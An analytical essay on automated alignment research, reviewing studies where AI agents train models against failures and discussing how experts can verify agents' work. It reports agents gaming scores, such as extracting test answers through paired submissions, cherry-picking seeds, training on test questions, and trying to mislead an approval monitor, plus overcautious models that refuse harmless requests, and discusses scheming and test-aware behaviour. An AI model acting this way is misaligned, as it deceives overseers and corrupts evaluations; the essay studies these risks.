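The first version of the study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gives these results for the best method on each failure:

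| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in an adversarial disguise | 67% |
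| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Abandons the truth to agree with the user | 26% |

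These figures are probably a little too high, because each is the best of many noisy scores. Chen and colleagues therefore ran three more tests.

For each failure, they first used a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten. Some of these tests were more demanding than others. For prompt injection, the new benchmark had the model use tools, which the scored benchmarks did not. For power seeking, it used new games from a benchmark that the agents had already optimised for.

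They also applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the improvement persisted. They then tested the trained models with Petri, an auditing tool in which an auditor model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test, and a judge model rates the tested model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled both roles. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones on almost every type of failure and conversation length.

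A higher benchmark score didn't always mean better behaviour in the audit. On deception, the untrained model's Petri score was 7.5, where lower is safer. A method from the bottom of the rankings raised it to 8.1, one from the middle lowered it to 5.4, and the winning method lowered it to 5.7. The difference between the middle-ranked and winning methods is within the margin of error. On prompt injection, too, the middle-ranked method achieved most of the improvement. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure, so they can't tell whether further progress on the benchmarks had stopped helping or was helping too slowly to detect.

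Using several benchmarks seems to have been essential, because a high score on one could mislead. When a team of agents optimised for only one prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap there. On the other two, it closed 2.0% of one gap and made the model worse on the other. Three teams that each optimised for a single jailbreak benchmark got similar results, with almost no average improvement on the tests they hadn't optimised for.

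### Whether general ability survived

Training can also fix one behaviour by damaging something else, so Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's score on tests of general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) or instruction following (IFEval).

This check is rather lenient. A method fails only if the 95% interval around the trained model's score lies entirely below the interval for the untrained model. IFEval had 200 prompts, so a score of 70% has a margin of about 6 points either way, and the two intervals overlap until the drop reaches almost 13 points. The winning methods lowered the IFEval score for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and all ten still passed the check. Ten drops out of ten would be very unlikely if training had no real effect on following instructions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check "rules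 out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged". The first version of their paper described the methods as "preserving general capability", and the later version added "largely".

A model can also look safer by refusing more requests. In a separate week-long run, 12 agents trained a model with 32 billion parameters to avoid ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. The researchers had foreseen this problem and added a check for refusing harmless requests. The highest-scoring submission got 48.02 but failed this check, while the best submission that passed every check got 21.61. Of the 73 submissions that failed a check, 69 refused too much. Without the refusal check, the top score would have been more than twice as high and would have gone to an overcautious model.

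Another run used a weaker Claude model, Sonnet 5, to train an early version of Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The agent was optimising the Petri score, so Petri couldn't also be an independent test of the result.

### The comparison with experienced researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The participants had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They could spend up to eight hours on an idea, at $150 an hour, so the 30 ideas they submitted took at most 240 hours and cost at most $36,000. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees.

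The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero.

The comparison gives the agents an advantage. They could try a method, see its score and improve it, while the human participants submitted written proposals without seeing any results. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts. In its summary of the study, Anthropic contrasts 85% of the deception gap closed by the agents with 20% closed by people. But the 85% is an average of the best methods from several runs, while the 20% is an average of all six human proposals. On deception, the agents' best method was only about 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison but as support for a division of labour in which people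 choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them.

The human proposals got more expert attention than the agents' methods did. A second expert reviewed each human proposal for technical soundness and could ask for changes or reject it, whereas models reviewed the agents' proposals. The study therefore used experts to review 30 ideas that mostly scored poorly, and models to review the methods it recommends.

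### The weak-to-strong study

An earlier study helps explain the August study's elaborate precautions. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported on agents that worked on weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one. The weaker model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

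The agents optimised a single score, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model taught by the weak one} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model taught with correct answers} - \text{weak model}}$$

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of test questions right, and the strong model would get 80% if it learned from correct answers. If the strong model gets 75% after learning from the weak model's answers, the PGR is 0.75.

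The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people would prefer. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding results worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the improvement was half a point, which could easily be noise.

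The agents also found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- **Using patterns in the data.** On mathematics questions, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak model. On coding questions, an agent worked out which solutions came from the same model, and which models tended to be right.
- **Running the answers.** The coding task was to predict whether a program was correct. Agents wrote tests and ran the programs, which needed neither the weak model nor the strong one.
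- **Picking lucky runs.** An agent trained with many random seeds, kept the best result and used that model to train the next generation.
- **Extracting the test answers.** An agent submitted its predictions twice with one answer changed. Whichever version scored higher revealed the correct answer. Agents used this on the five questions they were least sure about.

The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work, because under looser limits the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully.

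The researchers couldn't detect the tricks from the score, because they all raised it, and had no rules for tricks they hadn't anticipated. They presumably found the tricks by examining what the agents had done. Anthropic says that the researchers detected and disqualified the entries, and that automated research will still need people to inspect both results and methods. Neither account reports how long the inspection took or estimates how many tricks the researchers missed.

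### Gaming in other tests

Testing a method on new data guards against shortcuts only if the new data lack them. Wen and colleagues had separate, harder test questions for mathematics and coding, and methods that exploited patterns in the data did well on those too. One reason is that the most common answer to a harder question can still be the right one.

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) built the *BAITBENCH* tasks, each with a known shortcut that they could remove. In one task, an agent has to predict a value from 50 measurements, and the same devices or users appear in the training and public test data. The agent can therefore look up a device's earlier values instead of learning how the measurements predict them. A hidden test set contains only new devices, so a method that relies on this lookup does much worse there.

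Model judges classified 57.1% of runs across seven agents as gaming the score. Telling the agents not to use such shortcuts lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. The agents often named the shortcut or questioned its validity while using it. They were models from earlier in 2026, and newer models may behave differently.

Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, found cruder cheating when they gave agents ten hours to improve a model's score on a benchmark. Some agents trained on the test questions, and some submitted a model that its developer had already tuned. A model judge checked for this, and any run it caught received the untrained model's score.

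By comparison, Chen and colleagues found little cheating. After the August runs, models read the full record of each of the 1,601 attempts, including the agent's reasoning, and flagged 39 (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten it imitated a benchmark's format in its training data, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approves proposals. Some attempts did more than one of these. None of the 39 became the reported method for any failure.

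The rate is low partly because agents couldn't see the test questions and a monitor had to approve their code before it ran. Prasad and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately planted temptations. The 2.4% also counts only the cheating that the models detected, and Chen and colleagues don't report validating their judges against human annotations, as Prasad and colleagues did. If the monitor caught only half of the cheating, the true figure would be close to 5%. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models.

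### Does the code match the write-up?

A benchmark score depends only on the trained model, so it doesn't show whether the agent described its method correctly. According to the agent's paper on the winning method for deception, the central idea is to train on pairs of examples that are identical except that one contains a true statement and the other a false one. The model should then learn to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything it reads. These pairs are only part of the training data, which has six kinds of example. If a bug had left out the true statements, the rest of the data might still have raised the score, and the agent would have credited an idea it never tested.

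This may not matter much to someone who only wants the trained model, but it matters more to a researcher who builds on the paper's idea or reimplements the method for another model.

The second monitor is an automated faithfulness check meant to catch such cases. It rejects a method if the code does something materially different from the paper, or if the paper omits a detail that a reader would need to repeat the run. Chen and colleagues don't report its precision or recall. On SciCoQA, a single model checking papers against their code missed many of the known mismatches. The monitor may do better, because each method is a self-contained program and its author writes the paper specifically for the check. Planting mismatches in approved programs would test this with fairly little effort.

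Chen and colleagues acknowledge this gap elsewhere in the study, when they test whether more training data led to better scores. They took the amount of data from the agents' papers, and they note that the code may have loaded a different amount.

### Why a fix works

Even when code faithfully implements a method, it can be unclear which part of the method made it work. The agents' methods grew more complex over time, and a method that uses six kinds of training data can succeed because of just one of them.

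Chen and colleagues looked into this for sycophancy by restricting what the agents could do and rerunning the search. The table shows the best result of each run.

| What the agents could use | Gap closed |
| --- | --- |
| Imitating example answers, any data | 4.5% |
| Imitating example answers, public data only | 6.0% |
| Imitating example answers, plus matching a frozen copy of the model | 18.7% |
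| Any method | 26.4% |

In the third run, the model also learned to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself. This addition produced most of the improvement, while free choice of data made little difference. The ordinary scores would not have shown this. But each setup was run only once, for one failure and one model, so the explanation may not apply to the other nine failures.

### The reading that people still did

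With benchmarks as graders, the expert work came earlier. Before accepting a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses. They checked that the answer key was right, that the benchmark differed from the others in its set, and that bad responses showed the failure being tested and not just a misunderstanding of the task.

They don't say how long this took. Each of the ten failures has four to six benchmarks, counting the unseen one, which makes 40 to 60 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks, and therefore 2,000 to 3,000 questions and responses. At two minutes each, which is only a guess, reading them would take between 70 and 100 hours, or about three or four minutes for each of the 1,601 methods. Any time the researchers spent on candidates they rejected would be extra.

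This takes very little expert time, but a flawed benchmark can mislead every agent that optimises it, whereas an expert who misjudges one paper gets only one verdict wrong. Reading 25 questions gives limited protection, because even if the answer key is right on all 25, as many as 11% of the benchmark's answers could plausibly be wrong.

Reading a sample also can't show whether a benchmark measures the property people care about. The deception benchmarks test whether a model lies under pressure. Chen and colleagues point out that lying on instruction is a different behavior, and that a fix for one may not work for the other. They chose their unseen benchmarks to test the same kind of failure as the scored ones, so the 82% is evidence about one kind of lying by a model with two billion parameters, and much weaker evidence about deception in general.

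Wen and colleagues write that in the April study they spent "far less time" understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent proposing them, but they don't report the number of hours. They also expect solutions to become harder to verify if agents are rewarded only for results.

### Why the researchers chose these failures

Chen and colleagues give three reasons for working on well-characterised failures. Public benchmarks already offer a proxy for success. Progress is slow because researchers have to propose each method, run it and check that it generalises. The work is also comparatively safe to automate, whereas *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis and colleagues, 2026) argues that flawed human judgment can fail to catch agents' errors on tasks that are hard to supervise. The first version of the study said that "an objective benchmark, not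 a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The later version refers to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations", which is more accurate because people chose and checked the benchmarks.

They set aside two kinds of alignment work as hard to supervise. One is scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on work that people can't easily judge. The other is eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows even when nobody can check the answer. They also say that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days would allow far fewer attempts than a 30-minute training run does.

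The April study tackled a measurable version of scalable oversight. Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation. The researchers had the correct answers to every test question and hid them from the agents, so they could calculate exactly how well the strong model had learned from its weak teacher. People supervising a system more capable than themselves would often not have these answers.

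## Whether more expert hours would be enough for alignment research

Anthropic's agents worked on failures that already had benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that people find hard to supervise. Some AI developers propose that agents do that research too, to work out how to align systems far more capable than people. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper that disputes one version of this plan, says some forecasters expect most alignment work to happen within a critical period of 6 to 12 months. If checking a new study took 62 hours, as in the earlier estimate based on PaperBench, one specialist could check about 16 studies in six months.

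A developer with enough money could hire hundreds of specialists, but that would not help much with questions that experts tend to get wrong in the same way. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026) that alignment research depends partly on such questions.

The difference can be put in a formula. Suppose $k$ experts estimate the same quantity, such as the risk that a model is unsafe. Each estimate contains a bias $b$ that all the experts share, plus an individual error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The typical error of their average is

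$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}}.$$

If experts share a bias of 10 percentage points and have individual errors of 20, one expert's estimate is typically off by 22 points, the average of four by 14, and the average of a hundred by just over 10. A developer can reduce the effect of individual errors by paying for more experts, so that part is a limit of cost, but the shared bias is a limit of judgment and stays at 10 points however many experts the developer hires.

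### The safety assessment

Bowkis and colleagues treat an overall safety assessment as the final product of automated alignment research. This assessment estimates the probability that the next generation of agent is not scheming. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimated probability is high enough, the developer deploys the agent, which then helps to assess its own successor. The paper assumes that the agents doing the research are not scheming themselves. It focuses on assessments that look convincing but are wrong, and sets aside the case where the research fails and everyone knows it.

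The paper divides the work behind an assessment into crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answers. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, though some are still easy to supervise. For example, most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even though few could define one precisely. Other fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise because human judgment about them is systematically flawed. Physicists in the 19th century widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, without good evidence for it. Consulting more physicists would not have corrected the mistake. Correcting it required Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

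Two tasks that are hard to supervise matter most for the assessment. The first is deciding what a measurement implies about the property people care about. Nobody can safely put an advanced AI where it could do serious harm and see what happens, so researchers run honesty tests or study weaker models, then judge what the results mean for the real system. The second is combining many pieces of evidence into one probability.

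In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, agrees that automated alignment research is a hard fuzzy task but doubts that this has to delay it. He points out that researchers can already measure progress in several areas. For example, they score weak-to-strong training by the performance gap recovered and production models by automated audits. In other areas, they could write a rubric, let agents optimise for it, and refine it until it was hard to game. They could also have agents replicate the most interesting findings many times.

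His best argument is that people only need to build an AI researcher that they can trust and that is as good at alignment research as they are, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. They could read and understand its work because alignment research is their own field. If people could eventually have solved the problem, an AI researcher of the same ability could too, and much faster.

Leike also admits that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, even though it devoted much of its supervision research to them. The measures he lists are less reliable than they sound. In Anthropic's April study, agents raised their score, the performance gap recovered, with tricks that couldn't be detected from the score alone. The argument that people could read the work is stronger, because it applies to the first systems that would do this research. But someone would still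 have to read it, and reading doesn't remove a bias that the readers share.

### Faithful code and misleading experiments

Bowkis and colleagues list writing code for an experiment among the crisp tasks, and faithfulness mostly belongs there too. If a paper describes a running average and the code uses a batch average, experts who look will agree that the two don't match. The limit on checking faithfulness is therefore mainly the cost of expert time. Bowkis and colleagues add that tasks that seem crisp contain many small judgment calls, such as which behaviours to test for and how to present the results.

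Unfaithful code still matters because its results go into the safety assessment. Suppose an agent tests whether a model behaves better when it thinks people are watching. The write-up describes two versions of each task, one that mentions monitoring and one that doesn't. Because of a wrong setting, the code runs the monitored version both times. The agent finds no difference and concludes that the model behaves just as well when nobody is watching, and this conclusion goes into the assessment as evidence against scheming.

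In research on making models more capable, people often discover a mistake like this later, when they build on the method and it doesn't work. But when a safety test is wrongly reassuring, nobody has a reason to look again. An expert who read the code could have found the error, perhaps within minutes.

A faithful experiment can be just as misleading. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent writes a test for scheming and names the file `scheming_test.py`. If the model under test sees the name, it can tell it is being tested and may behave well for that reason. The result would then be worthless, even if the code did exactly what the write-up describes and passed every criterion in a faithfulness rubric.

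### Why agents' errors could be harder to spot

A human researcher is unlikely to reveal a test in its file name, so a reviewer is unlikely to look for this error. Bowkis and colleagues call such errors alien mistakes. This one is easy to fix once noticed, since a short program could check the file names in every later experiment. But models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so they might recognise a test written by an agent from its style, which few reviewers would think to check.

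Developers train agents partly on human approval, which makes the problem worse because it discourages the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors of a kind that reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 10 of a kind that they catch 10% of the time. Reviewers then catch 83% of the errors. If training removes 90 of the first kind and one of the second, they catch only 52% of the remaining errors.

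In this example, the number of errors that get past the reviewers falls from 19 to about 9, so the work has improved. But people may go on trusting the review as if it still caught 83% of errors. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that agents' research could contain more errors after human review than people's research does. That is possible, but it doesn't follow from this effect alone.

Some solutions may also rest on arguments that people can't follow at all, for example because they use concepts that no person has.

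Careful reviewers who know all this would probably give agents' papers less weight. If they discounted the papers enough, the papers would be less useful but wouldn't lead anyone to deploy a dangerous model. But without knowing how often agents' errors get past review, reviewers could easily misjudge how much to discount the papers.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

The assessment can be wrong even if every paper is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers written by agents. Each gives evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, but all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave.

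An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose an assessor reads ten papers, each reporting one test of the agent, and beforehand thinks the agent is as likely to be scheming as not. An honest agent always passes, and a scheming agent passes half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming agent passes all ten with probability $1/1024$, so ten passes reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%.

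Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, and that a scheming agent would then pass every test. Let $q$ be the probability that a scheming agent passes all ten:

$$q = 0.1 + 0.9 \times \frac{1}{1024} \approx 0.101, \qquad P(\text{scheming} \mid \text{ten passes}) = \frac{q}{1+q} \approx 9.2\%.$$

The risk is about 90 times higher than the assessor would estimate by treating the papers as independent. A thousand more papers of the same kind would reduce the risk only to 9.1%.

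Reading each paper more carefully wouldn't help, because the error isn't in any one paper. Someone has to notice that the papers share a theory and judge how likely that theory is to be false. Some connections between papers are easy to find, such as a shared technique for looking inside a model. Others are hidden, and groups of papers can depend on each other even when no two of them do. The agents also share weights and training data, and their human reviewers share biases.

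An assessor could rely on a few key papers instead, which would make the connections easier to trace. But if an agent chose the papers, the assessor would have to trust its choice.

### What more expert hours would buy

More expert time would help with some of these difficulties far more than with others.

| Difficulty | What more expert hours would do |
| --- | --- |
| Agents write more than people can read | Solve it, if enough qualified people exist |
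| Code doesn't match the write-up | Find most cases |
| Mistakes of an unfamiliar kind | Find some, and turn each into a cheap automatic check |
| Errors that survive training because reviewers miss them | Help only if new reviewers notice different things |
| Papers share a hidden assumption | Help only if someone thinks of the assumption |
| Arguments that no person can follow | Nothing |
| Claims that are unsafe to test directly | Nothing |

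Even the first row depends on more than money. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), Joe Carlsmith notes that alignment is a young field with few experts who can give feedback. Less qualified people can't replace them. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of online crowd workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if someone split up the task and AI systems debated the issues in front of them.

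*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) describes five bottlenecks in human supervision. A larger budget would ease two of them, at least while someone with the right expertise exists: limited attention and throughput, and verification that goes beyond the supervisor's expertise. It would do less for the other three, which are biased judgment, contested values and difficulty in reasoning about what would have happened otherwise.

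AISI's research agenda on human supervision, *Cognitive Science*, identifies attention as a problem for people who audit agents' work. They may see a long stream of material that is nearly all fine, which makes it hard to stay alert for the rare failure. They may also be unfamiliar with the code. The agenda leaves open whether judges should spend longer on each decision and so make fewer of them. It cites research suggesting that extra time helps most on questions of moderate difficulty, so people should decide quickly on very easy and very hard ones.

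The table's last row comes from *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the institute's alignment team. Developers who want an AI that makes money can train it on a virtual trading account, then a real one, then perhaps a company. Each step gives more direct feedback at a higher risk, but the losses are bearable. The direct test of whether a superintelligence is aligned is to deploy it, and if it isn't aligned, there may be no second attempt. In other sciences, later results correct flawed judgment, but a safety assessment has to be right before deployment.

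### Automating the testable work first

Carlsmith suggests an order of work that might avoid these limits. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work only has to improve a number. Some resembles normal science, where people have a good record of judging experiments, predictions and proofs. The rest is conceptual, and people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing, as in philosophy.

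Much alignment research is testable. Researchers can run experiments on models at computer speed and look inside them, which gives them better access to their subject than most biologists have. Carlsmith therefore expects that agents will be able to take over the testable work first. They could then do a huge amount of it to improve the methods for evaluating conceptual work.

For example, researchers could withhold recent string theory results from a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory unaided, can use the model to reach the same results. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether a new method helps people find them. Finally, they could train a model on easy problems, test it on harder ones they can still mark, and use the results to predict how it will do on problems they can't mark.

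Bowkis and colleagues object to the last step because nobody can directly measure how well an ability carries over to a task on which they can't evaluate performance. But they propose much the same experiments, using tasks that specialists find easy to judge and non-specialists find hard. The specialists' answers show whether a method helps the non-specialists. This would be a good use of expert hours, because one set of expert answers could test many methods.

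The two sides also agree that some conceptual judgment is unavoidable. Carlsmith accepts that a safety case for the first human-level AI researcher is partly conceptual, since someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of the risk. He is cautiously optimistic that people could do most of that part themselves. Bowkis and colleagues think human judgment is weakest there. They disagree largely about how badly people combine evidence, and neither work measures this.

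*Automation collapse* (2024), an earlier post from the institute, explains what people would have to check if they relied on experiments. It compares three arrangements.

| Who designs the alignment method | What people check |
| --- | --- |
| People, with AI filling in details | That the design is safe whatever details the AI supplies |
| AI | Test results for the models that the method produces |
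| AI | The test results, the method itself and the AI's reasoning about it |

Anthropic's August study comes close to the second arrangement, which seems to save people most of the work. The post argues that this arrangement reduces to the first. If people trust a method only because it passed their tests, they are trusting the whole set-up of agent, environment and tests. They need an argument that this set-up would catch an unsafe model, just as they would for a method they had designed themselves. If the argument is that the agent won't optimise hard enough to defeat the tests, they need to know why it won't. Anthropic's April study suggests that this is difficult, because limiting agents' submissions worked only when the limit was very strict.

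The post doesn't treat the collapse as necessarily bad. People have to make the argument about the set-up only once, however many methods the agents propose, so the expert time per method can be very small. But they can't skip the argument, and making it requires the kind of judgment that Bowkis and colleagues worry about.

The third arrangement avoids the collapse, but experts have to assess new reasoning each time. For instance, an agent might try many paraphrases of a harmless prompt until one made a model misbehave. The misbehavior could be a sign of misalignment or a quirk that would almost never come up in practice. To tell which, an expert would have to understand how the agent found the prompt and decide what counts as realistic.

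### Splitting a judgment into parts

Even if experts can't reliably judge a whole safety assessment, they may be able to judge small pieces of it. Many proposals for scalable oversight rely on this idea. In a debate, for example, one AI defends a claim and another attacks it until they reach a single step on which the claim depends, and a person judges only that step. If this worked well, the limit would again be the cost of checking rather than people's ability to judge, because they would answer many easy questions instead of one that is too hard.

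Bowkis and colleagues give two reasons why splitting a safety assessment into pieces may not work. First, some of the pieces are still fuzzy. For example, experts might have to judge how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to whether the next agent is scheming. They may disagree, and if they get it wrong, every assessment that cites the experiment could be wrong too. Splitting is still useful if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, but the paper leaves open whether they are.

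The second reason is that someone has to combine the pieces into an overall assessment. Debate breaks a claim into a deductive argument, in which the conclusion follows if every step is right. But the pieces of a safety assessment are probabilities that depend on one another, as with the ten papers that share a theory. The paper finds no existing method that combines them satisfactorily.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) also studied how people judge a question that an AI has split up. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, 416 people judged 3,957 items, such as whether a chatbot was lying or whether an agent's plan was unsafe. In one condition, Gemini divided each question into subtasks, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

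Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 62.5% to 64.5%. But accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the questions Gemini got wrong, so people corrected fewer of its errors. One likely reason is that Gemini left them little to do. On one dataset, it had already answered 96% of the subtasks. Spending much more time also did not consistently make people more accurate.

These people were crowd workers, not alignment experts, and they may not have been randomly assigned to conditions. Still, Shi and colleagues cite an earlier study that gives similar reason for caution. Splitting tasks helped with factual questions but failed completely at detecting deception, because the subtasks covered the topic of a conversation, not whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

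The study also gives a reason to keep paying for human judgment. When people worked without assistance, their errors correlated less with a model's (0.41) than two models' errors did with each other (0.60). An expert's independent opinion may therefore add something that a second model can't, even if the expert is no more accurate. To preserve that independence, Shi and colleagues suggest asking for the person's judgment before showing any advice, or showing the model's evidence without its verdict. Either would probably take more expert time than approving answers a model has already filled in.

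## How many expert checks it takes to trust an automated grader

Experts can mostly settle whether code implements a described method, so we can calculate how many expert checks a project needs for a given goal. Estimating what share of an agent's studies are faithful takes a fixed number of checks, however many studies the agent writes, while certifying every study takes a check for each one.

The calculations below use 12 expert-hours per check, the time Starace and colleagues assumed for grading one PaperBench submission. This excludes the time spent writing criteria, so totals for new studies could easily be several times higher.

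### Estimating a rate and certifying a study

Suppose experts check $n$ studies chosen at random, and the true share of faithful studies is $p$. To estimate $p$ with a 95% margin of error $m$, they need

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{m^2}.$$

The most checks are needed when $p = 0.5$, where a margin of 5 points takes 385 checks, or 4,620 expert-hours. A share far from one half takes fewer. If about 90% of the studies are faithful, 139 checks are enough for the same margin. The total number of studies isn't in the formula and matters only for a small, closed collection. If the agent has written 1,000 studies and the result doesn't need to cover later ones, 278 checks are enough even at $p = 0.5$.

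A developer may instead want to show that failures are rare. If 1% of studies are unfaithful, the chance that $n$ random checks find no failures is $0.99^n$, which drops below 5% at $n = 299$. The developer therefore needs about 300 checks without a failure, or 3,600 hours, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of studies are unfaithful. If one check finds a failure, the developer needs 473 checks in total. Even an agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% would pass all 300 checks only 22% of the time.

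| Aim | Checks | Expert-hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate the faithful share to within 5 points | 385 | 4,620 |
| Show that under 1% are unfaithful, if no check fails | 300 | 3,600 |
| Certify each of 1,000 studies | 1,000 | 12,000 |
| Certify each of 10,000 studies | 10,000 | 120,000 |

If 10% of studies are unfaithful, someone who builds on one study has a one in ten chance of choosing an unfaithful one, and knowing the overall rate doesn't help them tell which studies those are. An automated grader gives a verdict on each study, but someone has to measure how often it is wrong.

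Recall takes the most expert time to measure. Estimating a recall of about 90% to within 5 points requires 139 studies that are unfaithful. If one study in ten is unfaithful, experts would have to check about 1,390 random studies to find that many, which would take 16,680 hours. The main reason to plant errors is to avoid this work, although models tend to find planted errors more easily than natural ones.

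### Stretching expert labels with a grader

For estimating a rate, a grader can make each expert label go further. The grader scores all $N$ studies and experts check a random $n$ of them. The estimate is the grader's average over all the studies, plus the average difference between expert and grader on the studies that both have scored:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (e_j - g_j).$$

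Here $g$ is the grader's verdict and $e$ the expert's, with 1 for faithful and 0 for unfaithful. Suppose the grader passes 88% of 10,000 studies. In a random sample of 200, it passes 178 (89%) and the experts pass 162 (81%). The grader's pass rate is 8 points too high on the sample, and subtracting this from 88% gives a corrected estimate of 80%. This method, called prediction-powered inference, removes the grader's bias even if its cause is unknown.

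A poor grader adds noise as well as information, so it is better to give its scores a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar e_n + \lambda\,(\bar g_N - \bar g_n).$$

The bars are averages over the $n$ checked studies or over all $N$. Setting $\lambda = 0$ ignores the grader, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the simple correction when the checked studies are among the $N$. If the grader has scored an unlimited number of studies, $\bar g_N$ has no sampling error, and the variance of the estimate is

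$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_e^2 - 2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(e,g) + \lambda^2\sigma_g^2\right).$$

This is smallest at $\lambda = \mathrm{Cov}(e,g)/\sigma_g^2$, where it equals

$$\frac{\sigma_e^2\,(1-\rho^2)}{n},$$

with $\rho$ the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the experts'. Experts working alone would have a variance of $\sigma_e^2/n$. The number of labels needed for a given precision therefore falls by the factor $1-\rho^2$.

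With $\rho = 0.7$, the factor is 0.51, so experts need 197 checks instead of 385, and 2,364 hours instead of 4,620. The saving is smaller if the grader has scored fewer studies. With 1,000 graded studies, experts need 242 checks to estimate the agent's underlying rate equally well.

A grader can agree with experts on most criteria and still have a correlation with them below 0.7. The invented grader from earlier agreed with experts on 86 of 100 leaf criteria, but its correlation with them is only 0.60, so it would save 36% of the labels. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found in simulations that worthwhile gains begin at about $\rho^2 = 0.4$ and that there is little to gain below 0.2. The invented grader's $\rho^2$ of 0.36 is just below 0.4.

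Arawjo also says that experts should label at least 30 randomly chosen items for each system under comparison. Whoever tunes the grader must use other data, because a grader tuned to fit the labelled items will look better on them than it is. The correction is necessary even when agreement is high. In one simulation with pass/fail verdicts, a biased grader had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, a level of chance-corrected agreement that researchers often call "almost perfect", but tests on its uncorrected scores still found a difference that didn't exist about 37% of the time.

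If a grader is better at some items than at others, experts can spend more of their time where it is weak. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) gives an example with two groups of 500 items, where $\rho^2$ is 0.8 in the first group and 0.3 in the second. Matching the precision of 200 expert ratings takes 94 ratings, 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. By the same formula, sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101, so the saving is modest. In a PaperBench-style rubric, experts would spend more time on code criteria and less on matching results. Planning the split requires an estimate of $\rho$ before the study starts, usually from a pilot, and if the pilot overestimates $\rho$, the study will have too few labels.

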